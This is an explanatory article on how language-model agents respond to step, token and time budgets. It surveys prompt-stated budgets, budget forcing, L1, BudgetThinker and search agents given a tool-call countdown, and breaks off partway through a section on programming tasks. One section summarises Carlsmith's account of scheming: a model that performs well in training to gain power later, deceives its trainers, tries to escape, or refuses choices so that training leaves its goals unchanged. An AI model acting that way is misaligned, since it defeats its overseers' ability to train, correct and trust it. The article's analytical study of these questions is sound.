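# How language-model agents respond to step, token and time budgets

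## Budgets, limits and three explanations of budget-sensitive behaviour

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, reasons about it, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, and reads the result, then repeats the process until it stops or is cut off. Each pass takes time and costs money, so the people who run agents set budgets that limit the number of steps, tool calls, minutes or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one). Developers often include the budget in the text that the model reads, and some agents respond by making more tool calls in each step or by stopping work to write up what they have.

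Budget sensitivity means a measurable change in behaviour when the stated or remaining budget changes. The agent may only be following a constraint in its context. Training under a limit may instead have taught it to stop at about that length, or its goal may include a deadline, so that nothing after the deadline counts. These explanations look much the same in everyday use, and an experiment to separate them has to track what information the agent had, where the surrounding program would have stopped it, and what earned reward in training.

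### What an agent uses up

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The harness is the program around the model. It sends the model its input, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results and enforces any limits.

A step is one pass through an agent's loop, made up of the model's output and the environment's reply. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. In the first step, the agent runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it opens the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. In the fourth, it only reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because it called no tool. The run took four steps and five tool calls, because one step can include several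 calls. Anthropic calls a step a "turn" in this example, but its guide to token budgets uses "turn" for everything the agent does in response to one user message, which is a good reason to avoid the word.

Tokens are harder to count than steps because counters differ in which tokens they include. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the guide to a feature that gives Claude a token allowance for a whole run, describes a security audit with an allowance of 100,000 tokens. The agent generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a first tool call. The tool returns 2,800 tokens, the agent generates 4,000 more, a second call returns 1,200, and the agent writes a report of 6,000. The total is 19,000, including tool results. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, count only the tokens the model generates, which would give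 15,000 for the same run. Inspect, the software that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains for testing models, counts all tokens by default, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. Its total would be roughly 36,000, because the harness resends the whole history with every request.

A time budget can refer to elapsed time or to working time, which excludes waits for a busy model or for a person's approval. Inspect can limit either one. An agent can count its steps from the transcript, but it learns the time only if a tool or a message shows it.

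In addition to all of these, a model has a context window, the largest number of tokens, including its own output, that it can take into account at once. Nobody chooses it to suit the task, but it can still end a run. A countdown is a repeated message that states how much of a budget or limit remains. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 automatically receive one for their context window, and other researchers have given search agents a running count of their remaining tool calls.

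### Stated, enforced, rewarded

"The agent had a budget of ten steps" can mean that the prompt contained the number, that the harness stopped the agent after ten steps, or that training rewarded the agent for staying within ten. Any one of these can be true without the others. A stated budget is a limit given in the model's input. An enforced limit is where the harness or the training run cuts the agent off, whether or not the input mentions it.

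Claude receives a countdown of its task budget, which Anthropic calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Anthropic warns that Claude may exceed the budget when stopping partway through an action would do more harm than finishing it. A separate setting caps the output of each request and truncates anything over the limit.

By contrast, the step cap in Anthropic's agent software and the caps in Inspect stop the run whether or not the model knows the number. With Anthropic's cap at two, the test-fixing run above would have ended before the edit, with an error and no final message. UK AISI notes that Inspect still scores whatever the agent had produced when the run stopped, nearly always as incorrect. An evaluator's code can look up how much of an allowance remains, and the evaluator decides whether to show the agent that figure. Enforcement can also be inexact. Anthropic's software checks spending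 against its cap only after each response arrives, so a run can exceed the cap by the price of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

Reward comes in with reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts receive scores and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, held the statement fixed and varied the consequence. Every agent that they trained read its total and remaining budget at each step. What differed was the treatment of an episode, one complete run of a task in training, when it reached the budget. Four of their schemes show the range:

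| Training scheme | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Run that exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | 1 | 0 | 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | Cannot occur: the run ends at the budget |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0, even for a success |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1, even for a success |

The agents in the first row saw the same figures as the others, but their usage changed with the difficulty of the task and only slightly with the stated budget. So an agent can read a budget at every step and mostly ignore it. When an agent does pace itself, the prompt may be only part of the reason.

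### Three explanations and what they predict

The first explanation, the instructed constraint, is that the agent paces itself because its input contains a limit. It keeps to ten steps for the same sort of reason that it answers in French when a user asks it to.

A learned default length would work differently, even if the resulting behaviour looked similar. Suppose that training cuts every run off at ten steps and gives no reward for unfinished work. Runs that finish within ten steps earn more reward, so training makes them more common, and the model learns to finish at about that length even if no message ever mentions the limit. Obedience to instructions also comes from training, but it depends on the budget being stated, whereas a learned default does not.

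The third explanation is that the agent's goal has an internal deadline, so the agent gives weight to outcomes up to some time and none to later ones. This is a claim about the agent's goal, whereas the other two explanations concern only how it uses its steps.

Each explanation makes predictions for three changes to the set-up.

| Explanation | The statement disappears | The statement is false | An action has effects after the limit |
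|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed constraint | Pacing disappears too | The agent follows the false figure | The agent weighs the later effects as the task seems to require |
| Learned default length | The agent still stops at about the usual length | The usual length wins over the figure | The agent does what was usual in training, however large the later effects |
| Goal with an internal deadline | Pacing continues if the agent can locate the deadline in some other way | The agent goes by the best evidence of the real deadline | Later effects get no weight |

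The first two columns separate obedience from habit fairly well. Suppose an agent trained on ten-step runs is given thirty steps and a prompt with no number in it. If it still finishes around step ten, it is not responding to a stated budget.

They do much worse at distinguishing an obedient agent from one whose goal has a deadline. An agent whose goal covers only what happens before the run ends needs to know when that will be, and the countdown is usually its best evidence. If the countdown is false, the agent will probably follow it, just as an obedient agent would. If the countdown is removed, the agent may not know how much of the run is left, so its pacing breaks down as well. That leaves the last column to separate the two explanations.

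### The machine example

Suppose an agent has *n* steps left to produce units of something. Routine work yields 1 unit a step. Building a machine takes 3 steps, during which the agent produces nothing, and every step after that yields 2 units. The machine runs only while the agent operates it, so production ends when the run ends.

Routine work to the end gives *n* units, while building at once gives 2(*n* − 3). Delaying the build never helps, because each step of delay replaces a 2-unit step with a 1-unit step. So the agent should build at once when 2(*n* − 3) > *n*, or *n* > 6.

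| Steps left | Routine work | Build the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |

An agent that builds with ten steps left and sticks to routine work with five is sensitive to its budget, but this does not show that it cares about the deadline. Suppose one agent values units whenever they appear, and another values only those that appear before the limit. If a plan yields *P* units up to the limit and *F* units afterwards, the first agent ranks plans by *P* + *F* and the second by *P*. As long as production stops with the run, *F* is zero for every plan, so the two rankings are identical and both agents start to build once the budget reaches seven steps. Neither can act after the limit, so neither has any use for a plan that would produce units only later.

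The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. Whenever *F* is the same for every available plan, the two agents make all the same choices, including when to invest, when to hurry, and when to stop and write up. In that case, more observations of pacing can't tell them apart, however precise they are.

In a variant of this example, an agent with a working machine can use part of its final step to set the machine running unattended. This reduces output before the limit by 1 unit and adds 5 units after it. Starting from ten steps, the agent can finish with 14 units before the limit and none after, or with 13 before and 5 after. The first agent counts all the units, so it compares 18 with 14 and takes the option, while the second counts only those produced before the limit, so it compares 13 with 14 and declines.

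If the agents know about this option from the beginning, building is worth more to the first agent, 2(*n* − 3) − 1 + 5 in total. That is more than routine work yields whenever at least one step would remain to operate the machine. The first agent would therefore build with four, five or six steps left, where the second agent would still do routine work. The switching point now distinguishes the two agents, but only because the calculation includes an effect after the limit. An experimenter who wants a clean comparison should reveal the option at the last step.

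The task instruction must also ask for units without saying when they should be made. If it says "Make as many units as you can in ten steps", units made later don't count, so an obedient agent would decline the option that produces them even if it had no deadline of its own.

A habit would show up in a different part of the example, where the agent has fewer steps than it had in training. An agent whose training runs always lasted ten steps might begin every run by building, because that had always led to a better result. If it were truthfully told that five steps remained, it would still build, and would finish with 4 units instead of the 5 that routine work would have produced.

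### When the horizon is part of the objective

For some simple agents the horizon is known, because researchers write it into the objective. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that end at a time *T* from tasks that continue indefinitely but use short training episodes only to vary the agent's experience. In the first kind of task, the agent at time *t* maximises the sum of rewards from *t* + 1 to *T*, and later rewards don't count. They argue that such an agent needs the remaining time as an input, because otherwise it can't distinguish between moments that call for different actions.

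Their smallest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state is a trap that gives a penalty of 1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump, so that all the penalties fall after the limit. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this policy. The trade-off is the reverse of the one at the machine's last step, with a gain now and a penalty later. An agent with an internal deadline should disregard penalties that fall after it as much as it disregards benefits that do.

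Something similar happened with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When its input included the remaining time, the agent learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, which added distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

Pardo and colleagues then added an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state when an episode ran out of time, so that a timeout no longer meant the end of future reward. A robot trained this way, on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. The agent had learned to pursue a goal that extended past the training limit, so enforcing such a limit is, on its own, weak evidence that an agent's goal stops there.

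### Goals confined to the episode and goals that reach beyond it

The inference is harder still with a language model. Researchers can read the reward formula, but several different goals can earn the same reward. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might come to want coins in those ten minutes, or coins over all time, and either goal could do well in training. He calls the first a within-episode goal and the second a beyond-episode goal. He uses "episode" more strictly than usual, to mean the period over which training directly pressures the model to care about consequences. He also describes a model given five minutes for a maths problem, which may still care whether the problem gets solved after the time is up. Its behaviour during the five minutes may not reveal this.

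The difference matters because of what Carlsmith calls scheming, where a model performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their own training, if developers use baseline methods. Only a model whose goals depend on what happens later has a reason to scheme, so an agent whose goal ended with the run would have none. But Carlsmith points out that a model that seeks only reward on the current episode could still deceive its trainers, or even try to escape, especially if the episode is long.

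Calling a unit an episode does not determine whether training encourages an agent to seek reward beyond it. Carlsmith describes a game in which each day's agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent, and each day counts as an episode. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained with policy gradients, which directly strengthen whatever actions brought reward, took the point. Some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, ended up giving the points away almost 90% of the time, although the method was supposed to ignore later episodes.

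Step and token budgets add a further difficulty because they don't measure calendar time. Carlsmith imagines a model that learns in training to finish an assistant's chores within 100 clicks or keystrokes. It is unclear how many hours or days that limit would correspond to once the model works in the world, and he takes this as a reason to expect its goals to extend past the end of the episode. An agent could also decline the machine's 5 later units without having a deadline. His example is a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not about the answer's consequences.

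The machine's last step resembles a trade that Carlsmith proposes as a training method. The trainer offers the model a choice between coins now and coins later, and penalises it whenever it gives up the present coins. Carlsmith expects this to work best on a model that does not yet understand the training process. A model that understands the process and wants coins over all time has a reason to refuse the later coins, so that training does not change its goal. If a model understands the process, choosing the later coins is therefore much better evidence about its goal than choosing the present ones.

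## Telling a reasoning model how many tokens it may use

An agent without tools takes a single step. It reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, using up only the tokens it writes. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens. Developers have tried to shorten that reasoning by asking for less of it, by interrupting it, and by training the model to match a token count given in its prompt.

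### A budget in the prompt

In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) added "and use less than 50 tokens" to the common instruction "Let's think step by step". They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a word problem about how many hours someone's after-work activities take. With the common instruction alone, the model wrote 258 tokens. With the 50-token budget, it wrote 86 and still reached the right answer of 17 hours. When it answered without reasoning, it used 15 tokens and got the problem wrong.

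With a budget of 10 tokens, the model wrote 157 tokens, more than it wrote with a budget of 50. Han and colleagues call this effect token elasticity. They think a model that can't meet a very tight budget ignores it and goes back to reasoning at length. That can't be the whole explanation here, because 157 tokens is still far below the 258 the model wrote with no budget.

The rebound is also hard to find in their averages. In one test they set each budget as a fraction of the tokens the model used without one. Answers averaged 654 tokens when the budget equalled the unbudgeted length, 245 at a quarter of it, 222 at a sixteenth and 223 at a thirty-second. Some individual answers get longer under a tiny budget, but the average length falls to about 220 tokens and stays there as the budget shrinks further.

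The number does have some effect above the floor. When Han and colleagues doubled the budgets in another test, the average answer grew by about a third, from 211 tokens to 280. The model did not treat the budget as a limit, since it wrote 86 tokens when given a budget of 50. It seems to have responded as if asked to be brief, with the number as a rough guide to how brief.

### Searching for a budget, then training without one

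Because a budget can be too small to help, Han and colleagues search for a good budget for each question. The search starts from the number of tokens the model used with no budget and repeatedly halves it. For the 258-token answer above, it would try 129, then 64, then 32. It continues as long as the answer is correct and takes fewer tokens than the one before. Halving makes sense only if a question that fails at one budget also fails at every smaller one, and about 91% of a sample of school-level maths questions followed that pattern.

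The search requires the right answer, so it can't choose budgets for new questions. For those, the model estimates how many tokens it will need, and the estimate goes into the prompt. Over six sets of maths questions, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.75% to 81.03%. Accuracy fell more on college-level questions, from 78% to 70%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, lost less than a point on the same questions and went from 1,164 tokens to 678. Outputs could exceed the estimates. In one example, the model estimated 26 tokens and then wrote 68, compared with 271 when it had no budget.

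Han and colleagues also built a version that needs no budget in the prompt. They used the search to collect short, correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They then trained one variant of the same model to imitate those answers and another to prefer them to its usual longer ones. They tested both on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on GSM8K-Zero, whose questions already contain their answers.

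| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no budget in the prompt | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K-Zero accuracy | GSM8K-Zero tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77.56% | 242 | 65.04% | 251 |
| After imitating short answers | 78.57% | 140 | 78.43% | 78 |
| After learning to prefer short answers | 74.11% | 150 | 78.41% | 113 |

The model's answers stayed short after the instruction was removed, rather than returning to about 240 tokens, so training had made the effect of a stated budget last without the instruction. Answer length still varied with the question, and the imitating model wrote about half as much when the question already contained the answer. The model learned to write short answers only from examples, without any cut-off or reward for meeting a number. Han and colleagues did not test whether the trained model would write more if a prompt gave it a generous budget.

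### Budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the program that runs the model to control how long it reasons, a method they call budget forcing. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and called the result s1-32B. Its output contains a marker that separates the reasoning from the final answer. The program counts tokens as the model produces them. If the reasoning reaches the maximum, the program inserts the marker and the model writes an answer. If the model produces the marker too soon, the program replaces it with "Wait" and the model continues reasoning. In their example, s1-32B first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts and gets three after the program adds "Wait".

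None of this requires the model to be aware of a budget. A language model continues whatever text it is given, and the program has changed that text. The program enforces the limit, but the model is neither told about it nor rewarded for meeting it. Even if every response stays within the limit, that isn't evidence that the model is aware of the limit or would keep to it unforced.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with telling the model its limit. They ran each method at several settings on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for school students, and counted the runs that stayed within the limit. All five runs did so with budget forcing, but only two of five did with a token limit in the prompt. They concluded that the model "cannot reliably count tokens", even after training to do so. When they instead limited the number of reasoning steps, each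 of about 100 tokens, three of five runs stayed within the limit. The model wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer of them, so the total number of tokens hardly changed. A vague instruction to think for a short or a long time did affect how much it wrote.

Without intervention, s1-32B stops reasoning when it produces the end-of-thinking marker, and it solved 50% of the AIME problems that way. Budget forcing raised this to 56.7%, or two more problems. The model rarely produced short reasoning by chance. When the researchers resampled until an answer used fewer than 3,500 reasoning tokens, they needed 655 attempts per answer on average.

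The two parts of budget forcing, cutting reasoning off and extending it by adding "Wait", are not equally useful. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the relation between length and accuracy to the cut-off, which lowers accuracy at short lengths. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with a gain at the fourth insertion and a loss at the fifth. For programming tasks, *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports that forcing the model to switch to its answer controls length better than an instruction does. In that study, most models' accuracy rose over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off.

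A cap is much harsher when it doesn't prompt the model to answer. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) used the ordinary setting that stops generation at a given number of tokens. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B hadn't finished answering 59.7% of a set of PhD-level science questions, and each of those counted as wrong. LLaMA-3.3 70B failed to finish only 0.5%. The difference comes from how much each model usually writes, since nothing prompted either model to be brief.

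### L1 and a reward for the stated length

Reinforcement learning can make the number in the prompt matter. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction of the form "Think for 1,200 tokens" to every training question, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They started from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its reward was

*r* = *c* − α|*n* − *y*|

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens requested, *y* is the number written, and α is 0.0003. A miss of 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 in either direction, whether or not the answer is right. The resulting model is L1-Exact.

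This reward encourages the model to keep writing after it has solved the problem. Suppose the prompt specifies 3,600 tokens and the model finds the answer in 300. If it stops there, its reward is 1 − 0.0003 × 3,300 = 0.01, barely more than it would get for a wrong answer of the specified length.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second model, L1-Max, for users who only want an upper limit. Its reward is

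*r* = *c* × clip(α(*n* − *y*) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer now earns more the shorter it is, and one that runs slightly over still beats a wrong answer. With α at 0.0003 in both formulas, the rewards compare as follows.

| Answer | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens under | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, on target | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens over | 0.7 | 0.2 |
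| Wrong, on target | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens over | −0.3 | 0 |

The random targets matter as much as the formula, because L1-Exact had to use the requested number to score better than it would with a learned default length. If it had written 2,050 tokens every time, the middle of the range, it would have missed the target by 975 tokens on average and lost about 0.29 in reward per question.

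On maths problems, the average length of the model's answers was within about 3% of the request, but in that figure answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was about 18%, and another 500 steps of training reduced it to 10%. Control was weaker on subjects outside the training data. The average error was 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge, mostly because the model wrote less than requested when asked for long reasoning on questions that needed little.

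The model also reasons differently with a larger token budget. Phrases that signal checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512. In one example that requires adding 104,976 and 186,624, the model gets 391,600 with 512 tokens and answers incorrectly. With 3,600 tokens, it gets 291,600, checks the square root, and answers correctly. L1-Exact uses roughly the requested number of tokens on every problem, even easy ones, whereas L1-Max often reached the same accuracy with up to half as many tokens.

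Aggarwal and Welleck tested requests of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, all inside the range used in training, so their tests don't show what L1 would do if asked to think for 20,000 tokens. Their claim that the control generalises "out of domain" refers to new subjects, not new lengths. Others have trained on longer budgets. *CODA* (2026) describes a version of L1 with targets from 128 to 10,000 tokens, and *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model trained with both of L1's reward schemes on five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens.

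How L1 behaves with no token count in the prompt is also unknown. Every training question included one, Aggarwal and Welleck report no run without one, and *CODA* notes that users have to supply it. Without one, the model's outputs might return to their typical length before this training, or settle somewhere in the range used in training.

### BudgetThinker and a countdown inside the answer

L1 receives its token budget once, at the start, and then has to track its own progress. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a countdown. The prompt asks the model to answer within a certain number of tokens. Each time the model has used another eighth of that budget, the program inserts a special token, a symbol added to the model's vocabulary, that stands for the fraction remaining. These symbols appear every 500 tokens for a budget of 4,000 and every 1,000 for a budget of 8,000, so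 the same small set works for any budget.

A model has to be trained to use a new symbol. Wen and colleagues started with worked answers and gave each one a budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50, so a 1,430-token answer would get a budget of 1,450. The model could learn from these examples that answers end at about the same point as the countdown. They then used reinforcement learning, with 70% of the reward based on correctness, 15% on format and 15% on length. An answer that used half its budget received three quarters of the length reward, while one that exceeded its budget by a quarter received none.

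Wen and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with budgets of 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally a mixture of all four. At each stage, they measured how often it finished on its own within the budget on a set of 500 competition maths problems.

| Training so far | Budget 2,000 | Budget 4,000 | Budget 6,000 | Budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
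| 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| With the final mixture | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The last column suggests that these results don't simply show obedience to the stated budget. None of the reinforcement learning used a budget of 10,000 tokens, yet training with smaller budgets raised the success rate there from 85.6% to 98.6%. A model that had learned to give shorter answers in general would show the same improvement, and Wen and colleagues say that small training budgets encourage concise answers. But brevity doesn't fully explain the results. Among answers that finished within budget, BudgetThinker used more of its budget than ThinkPrune, a comparison model that had learned to be brief without a countdown and often stopped well before it needed to.

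Wen and colleagues tested a version without the inserted tokens, in which only the reward controlled length. It performed worse than the full system, and the gap between actual and requested length closed more slowly and less steadily during training. Inserting a token every 250 tokens worked better than inserting one every 50, and using the eight relative positions worked best. A countdown that gives the remaining budget as a fraction may be easier to use because the model doesn't have to relate a count to the total.

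These comparisons test how best to build the system. They don't show whether a finished BudgetThinker would lose its pacing if the countdown were removed, or stop early if the "one eighth left" symbol appeared halfway through. Wen and colleagues also don't report any run without a budget.

### What remains when the budget disappears

*Budget Internalization* (2026) compares the same model with and without a sentence at the start of its reasoning that gives it a budget of 4,000 tokens. L1 and BudgetThinker lack this comparison. The paper reports the comparison for both a base model and a version trained with the sentence in place.

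| Average response, in tokens | No budget stated | 4,000 tokens stated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27,300 | 23,400 |
| Trained with the stated budget | 5,600 | 2,500 |

The base model shortened its reasoning slightly when the prompt included a sentence stating its token budget, but it still wrote nearly six times the budget. Its accuracy on AIME problems was 76.1% with or without the sentence. The second model wrote 5,600 tokens without the sentence. If training had only taught it to follow the sentence, it should have written about 27,300, so most of the shortening did not depend on the sentence. Including the sentence halved the length again, so the model also responded to the stated budget.

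*Budget Internalization* also describes cutting off this model's answers at the stated budget, which may explain some of the drop to 2,500. The cutoff can't explain the 5,600, which is above the budget. The sentence also reduced the share of problems the trained model solved, from 52.2% to 38.3%.

This model saw the same number throughout training, so it could have done nearly as well by always writing about that much as by reading the prompt. L1 was trained on random targets, which removed that shortcut. This should have made L1 depend more on the instruction and have less of a default length, but only running it without a number in the prompt could confirm this. Models can also learn a length habit from a limit that no prompt mentions, and testing for that needs separate experiments.

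### Length instructions in newer models

Models without special training still follow a token budget only loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on school maths problems to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. The smaller, Qwen3-8B, used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, so quadrupling the budget lengthened its reasoning by a factor of only 1.7. Accuracy stayed flat. Both models tended towards a length that depended on the problem.

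An exact target is harder to hit. *Length Value Model* (2026) asked the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for specific lengths between 32 and 1,024 tokens, and the model missed by 71% on average. Adding a component that predicts how much text is still to come, and uses this to choose between possible next tokens, reduced the miss to 44%.

*ReasonIF* (2025) found that many reasoning models follow an instruction in their final answer but break it in the reasoning before it. This seems to be part of the difficulty with token budgets, since models usually use most of their tokens on reasoning. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was told to use fewer than five words when reasoning, but it ignored the limit and then answered the question correctly.

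Many companies let users set the amount of reasoning separately from the prompt, but the setting's effect depends on who runs the model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to several companies' models. According to the gateway's documentation, Anthropic's models apply a token ceiling directly, while for OpenAI's reasoning models the gateway converts the number into a general effort level. The documentation doesn't mention open-weight models. Two of these, DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3, averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 reasoning tokens at every setting, even with a ceiling of zero. R1 exceeded a ceiling of 1,024 tokens in 79% of calls, and Qwen3 did so in 52%. The limit may never have reached these models, but an experimenter who recorded only the requested budget would have concluded that they had ignored it.

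Even where the setting works, models can use only a small part of the budget. *ReasonLab* (2026) raised the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens for four model families from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on multiple-choice questions. Average reasoning grew by only 342 to 788 tokens, and the models used between 7% and 20% of the larger budget. If an agent was unlikely to reach its budget anyway, staying within it doesn't show that the agent is sensitive to the budget.

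Recent frontier models still struggle to meet word and character limits in ordinary answers. *IFHierBench* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on prompts that combine several requirements. Exact character, word and sentence counts were among the five kinds of requirement that the models failed most often. The researchers suggest that character counts are hardest because a widely used instruction-following test checks word counts but not character counts, so models have probably had less practice with them.

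*MA-Bench* (2026), which tests some of the newest models, asks for operational planning briefs of at most 3,000 words and cuts off any text beyond that before scoring. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 5,200 words on average, so the last two fifths of a typical brief went unscored. Qwen3.8-Max never reached the limit and scored higher, at 0.410 against 0.371. The researchers then reran every model with the limit deleted from the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B still wrote fewer than 1,800 words, so they had not needed the instruction to stay under 3,000.

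## Search agents shown how many tool calls remain

In *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents a running count of their remaining tool calls and measured whether this improved their performance. The researchers used existing models without further training, so any response to the budget had to come from what the agents read.

### The agent, its caps and the tracker

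The agent has two tools. "Search" takes a query and returns a list of results, each with a title, a short extract and an address. "Browse" takes an address and returns the text of the page. The harness keeps only the latest tool result in the input, so earlier findings remain only in the agent's own reasoning.

Each tool has a separate cap on calls. An agent can send several queries in one step, and each query counts toward the cap. The run ends when the agent answers or uses up either cap. The hardest test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer.

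The baseline agent works under these caps without the tracker. Liu and colleagues describe it as unaware of its unused resources, so it presumably had no running count. Its prompt may still have mentioned a limit, but they print the full prompt only for the tracker version.

The Budget Tracker adds a message after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. In the form that Liu and colleagues present, it ends "Make the best use of the available resources." The opening prompt also includes advice for each level of the budget:

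| Budget left | Searches | Pages | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise queries | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Under 10%, or one tool used up | 1 query or page in total, if essential | (see left) | Answer, or give "None" if still unsure |

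The prompt also tells the agent to adapt its strategy to the budget and to justify its choice of tools by what remains.

### What changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On BrowseComp, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the following averages per question.

| Agent | Cap on each tool | Searches | Pages | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| Baseline | 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
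| Baseline | 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Raising the baseline's cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a rigid strategy that ignores the budget. But an agent that doesn't know its cap can respond to it only when the harness stops the run, which happened on 9.2% of questions with a cap of 30 and on none with a cap of 100. About five more searches in each of the stopped runs would account for the whole increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, searched more and reached the cap of 30 on 43% of questions. Its average rose from 22.8 searches to 29.9 when the cap rose to 100, an increase that could also come without the agent noticing the cap.

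Liu and colleagues' account is that the agent stops when it thinks it has found the answer or decides that it is stuck. This would explain the steady average of about 14 searches, since such an agent would search about the same amount whatever the cap, as long as the questions stayed the same. A learned default length could also explain the average, but their account is simpler.

With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent made 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less than the baseline at a cap of 100. Their accuracy was effectively tied, differing by 0.2 points, or two or three questions. Comparing the agents at the same cap of 10 is more informative. There, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 32 questions, and led the agent to use more of its budget. The agent searched slightly more, read nearly twice as many pages and cost 31% more.

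The cost figures combine tokens and tool calls:

*C* = *C*<sub>tokens</sub> + Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>*P*<sub>i</sub>

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of calls to tool *i* and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the price of a call. Liu and colleagues set the price at $0.001 for a search or a page. At a cap of 100, the baseline's 15.6 calls therefore cost about 1.6¢ of the 9.9¢ total, and the rest went on tokens. A cap on calls controls most of the cost only indirectly, through the text that the calls return and the reasoning that follows.

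### Other models and other kinds of work

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on BrowseComp and two smaller sets of questions. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions in Chinese, and HLE-Search has 200 difficult academic questions that require a search. Each tool could be called at most 100 times. Each cell gives accuracy without the tracker, then with it.

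| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

These results are averages of three runs, with no error ranges. Some gains are very small in absolute terms, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of two or three questions on HLE-Search. But results were better with the tracker in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if it made no difference. The models tested are all large commercial ones, and smaller models can fail to respond to the same kind of message.

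The effect was much larger in programming. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix problems in real software. The agent works through a command line, and one cap covers all its tool calls.

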